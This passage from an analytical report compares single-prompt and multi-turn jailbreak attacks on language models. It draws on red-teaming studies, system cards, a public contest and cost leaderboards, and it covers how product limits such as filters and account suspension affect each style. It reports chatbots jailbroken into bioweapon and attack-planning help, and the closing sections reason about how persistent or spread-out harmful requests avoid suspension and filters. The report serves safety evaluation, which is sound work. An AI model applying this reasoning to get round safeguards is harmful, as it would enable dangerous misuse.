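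It is also unclear what Conley and Chang counted as one conversational attack. They describe it as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, but they count about 4.8 attacks per conversation, which would make sense if each message were an attack. If each attack was one message, GPT-5.4 was nine times as likely to fail per query in a conversation, and repetition can't explain the difference. If each attack was a series of messages, repetition might explain much of it. Conley and Chang give no turn limit that would settle this. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got past the filters within five turns. If each attack was a whole conversation of at most five turns, five independent prompts could nearly match the result on Grok without reasoning, but not the result on GPT-5.4.

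The direction of the gaps is more informative than their size. Gemini 3 Pro rose by 55 points and Nova Lite fell by 35, whereas easier prompts in one collection or more messages per attack in the other should move all the models in roughly the same direction. Some models are evidently weaker against Cisco's conversations and others against its single prompts, though the cause could be the kinds of request in each collection rather than the target's memory.

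The eight large gaps are probably not due to chance. Even if all the attacks within a conversation succeeded or failed together, leaving about 97 independent results per model, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's conversational rate would be about 9 points. The order of the eight lowest models, which lie between 7.89% and 16.20%, is much less meaningful.

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks by 45 percentage points and that of single-prompt attacks by 10. This setting mattered about as much as the choice between single prompts and conversations did for any model. Of the five families of conversational strategy that Cisco compared, Crescendo had the lowest success rate across the models, at 20.0%, and the best family reached 29.9%.

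### Conversations that start after a failure

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) used the same requests for both approaches, which Cisco did not. They sent 989 prompts about financial misconduct to nine open models. If a prompt failed, an attacker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, tried again, for up to five rounds in all. Three judge models assessed every reply, and an attack counted as successful only if at least two of them judged it a success.

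The two models with the lowest success rates on the first prompt have the most room for later gains. The second row for each model gives the share of the remaining requests that succeeded in that round.

| | First prompt | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, total so far | 53.3% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, share of remaining requests | 53% | 49% | 54% | 44% | 34% |
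| Qwen3-30B-A3B, total so far | 59.4% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, share of remaining requests | 59% | 14% | 21% | 16% | 15% |

The adaptive attack makes up to four more queries when a request fails, while the single-prompt attack it is compared with makes none. The added successes could therefore come from any combination of the extra tries, the different wording, the judges' feedback and the conversation itself. If attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, five tries at the first-prompt success rate would reach 97.8% on Nemotron and 98.9% on Qwen, more than the adaptive attack achieved on either.

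That calculation overstates what repetition alone would achieve, because some requests are harder than others. A better guide is the share of remaining requests that succeeded in each round. On Nemotron this share hardly fell for three rounds, even though the easier requests had already dropped out, so the later messages were probably better than the first. On Qwen it fell immediately, from 59% to 14%. A control that gave each failed request four fresh rewrites, without feedback or history, would show how much of either pattern depends on having a conversation.

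The target may not have had access to earlier turns. Dimino and colleagues call the procedure a dialogue, but their formula for a reply, $a_t = m(q_t)$, takes only the current message as input. Taken literally, that formula describes fresh-prompt search. The attacker's template is also limited to the original question, the latest reply and the judges' assessment.

They also conclude that longer interactions make the disclosures more severe, because a severity-weighted score got worse with each round. But the score also gets worse when there are more harmful replies. On Nemotron, the score was −0.211 after the first prompt, when 53.3% of requests had succeeded. Later rounds raised the success rate by 42.6 percentage points, but the score worsened by only 0.055, so the later successes may even have been milder.

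### Published results for recent models

Developers now often test single prompts and conversations separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreak tests.

Single-prompt and conversational tests can give different results about whether a new model is an improvement. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single prompts somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor" when it scores better on a set of evaluations. How Mythos 5.1 is judged therefore depends on how much weight each test gets.

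The security company Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but combines their results in the rates it reports for each model. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures help to compare models, but they don't show whether single-turn or multi-turn attacks worked better.

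Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They recorded 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt, counting each user message as an attempt. If messages succeeded independently, that would be about 13% per five-message conversation. Participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average, but about three quarters of them never broke a model. Success apparently depended heavily on who was attacking and for how long, so "human testing" is a poor unit of effort.

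Single-prompt and conversational attacks can also be compared by how much they cost to run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

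Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the US Government Accountability Office ran four covert tests on the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first and later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. As in the financial study, the testers succeeded after first failing, so persistence alone could explain some of their success.

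### Which attacks a real product allows

In many of the experiments, the attacker reaches the target through a programming interface and can open any number of conversations and supply any history. Chat products give users less freedom and often add other safeguards around the model. Cisco tested models without such safeguards, so its rates don't describe finished products.

A model can respond very differently with and without its outer safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards. An early version with the outer biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI later supplied a version that refused every request in this test even without the classifiers. Testing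 the model without outer safeguards is useful for finding such weaknesses, but an attacker using the public product would have faced those safeguards too.

Product limits also affect the two approaches differently.

| Product limit | Fresh-prompt search | In-conversation adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't edit earlier messages | No effect | A refusal stays in the history unless the attacker starts again |
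| A filter ends the conversation | Little effect, since the next prompt starts a new one anyway | The attacker loses the history built so far |
| The account has a message limit | Fewer revisions | Fewer turns, including preparatory ones |
| Repeated flagged messages lead to suspension | A high risk if every prompt contains the forbidden request | A lower risk if the early messages look harmless |

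CYGNET illustrates the second row. Its chat site ends a conversation once the circuit breaker detects harmful content, but the programming interface that Scale AI used lets the user continue. The testers' 70.4% success rate counts only successes before the first detection. Including later ones adds 17 behaviours and raises the rate to 77.5%, so ending the conversation would have stopped some attacks but not most of them.

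Suspension probably matters more for long searches. Suppose each openly harmful message has a 10% chance of getting the account suspended. An attacker who sends 25 such messages has a $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, chance of keeping the account. An attacker who makes the request openly in only two messages of a conversation has an 81% chance. Panfilov and colleagues gave PAIR and Crescendo nearly equal query budgets, but on a product with this rule the two methods would not be equally likely to use their full budgets before suspension.

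A monitor that reads whole conversations could reverse the advantage, because it may detect where a series of harmless-looking messages is heading, while separate prompts from separate accounts are harder to connect. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* identifies monitoring and access control as the two main kinds of safeguard at deployment. Access control makes replacement accounts harder to get, which hinders any attack likely to lose several accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, includes trust-based access among its safeguards. Where such checks work, sending 90 overt prompts is realistic for the developer's own testers but much less so for an outsider.
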